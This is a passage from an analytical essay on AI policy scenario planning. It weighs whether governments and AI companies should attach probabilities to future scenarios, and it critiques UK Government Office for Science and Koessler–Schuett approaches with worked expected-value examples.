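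OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and they predicted that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure. Koessler and Schuett suggest asking forecasters how much delays of different lengths would lower the chance of particular reactions, such as a rival releasing a similar model.

Studying a single decision this way takes much less work than building a full matrix. With ten events, one of which is the company's own release, experts need to give only 18 probabilities, two for each of the other nine events, instead of 100. The experts must, however, work out chains of events in their heads, such as a release attracting investment to a rival, which then releases its own model sooner. A company could start with the 18 questions and build a matrix only if the experts disagreed about such chains.

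Koessler and Schuett advise companies to begin with their own staff and existing software, and to bring in outside experts if the results are useful. This sensibly limits the cost, but employees who want to release a model may underestimate how strongly rivals would react. For an important release, at least some of the experts should have no stake in the decision.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

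Koessler and Schuett want companies to ask for probabilities instead of scores from −3 to +3. The Government Office for Science says the likelihood of its scenarios is outside the scope of its work. It argues that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

The best reason to use explicit probabilities is that people who avoid them often rely on implicit ones. The national champion has the highest average in the policy table, but only because the average treats all four futures as equally likely. If officials thought slow progress had a 40% chance, dominant companies 30%, cooperation 20% and an arms race 10%, the expected scores would be 5.0 for the champion, 6.5 for open models and 5.5 for the testing team.

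If scenarios are weighted equally, the probability of an outcome also depends on how the writers divide up the future. Progress is slow in two of the five British scenarios and one of CFG's five. Equal weights would therefore give slow progress a 40% chance in the British set and 20% in CFG's, although neither team estimated that chance.

The Government Office for Science also says it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, even though many companies compete at the frontier in its Open Frontier scenario. It gives no probability for this, so nobody can later say how accurate the judgement was. The office's claim about data is also too strong. It rewrote its 2023 scenarios largely because AI had advanced so much, which shows that evidence can narrow the range of plausible futures even if it can't identify the right one.

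However, there are good reasons not to assign each scenario a probability. The British scenarios can overlap, and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so a probability for Take-Off would apply to a world without the policies that officials are trying to choose.

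Probabilities can also mislead readers. An official who reads that Take-Off has a 5% chance may ignore it, although a 5% chance of losing control of AI would justify a lot of preparation. Some sets of futures can't support probabilities. The clusters in the Kilian study group states with similar ratings, and nobody estimated how likely each cluster is. A company that treated Accelerating Change as a forecast, perhaps because it looks most like 2026, would therefore have no estimate to rely on.

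A better approach is to give probabilities to clearly defined events with deadlines, then check whether the uncertainty affects the decision. In the policy example, officials choosing between the champion and the testing team only need to know whether the probability of the arms race is above or below 17%, if the other three futures are about equally likely. If informed estimates run from 5% to 40%, they don't determine the choice, and the testing team is a reasonable compromise. If they run from 20% to 40%, the champion has the higher expected score throughout that range, and a government that still prefers the testing team should be able to explain why it can't risk the champion's failure in a future of slow progress.
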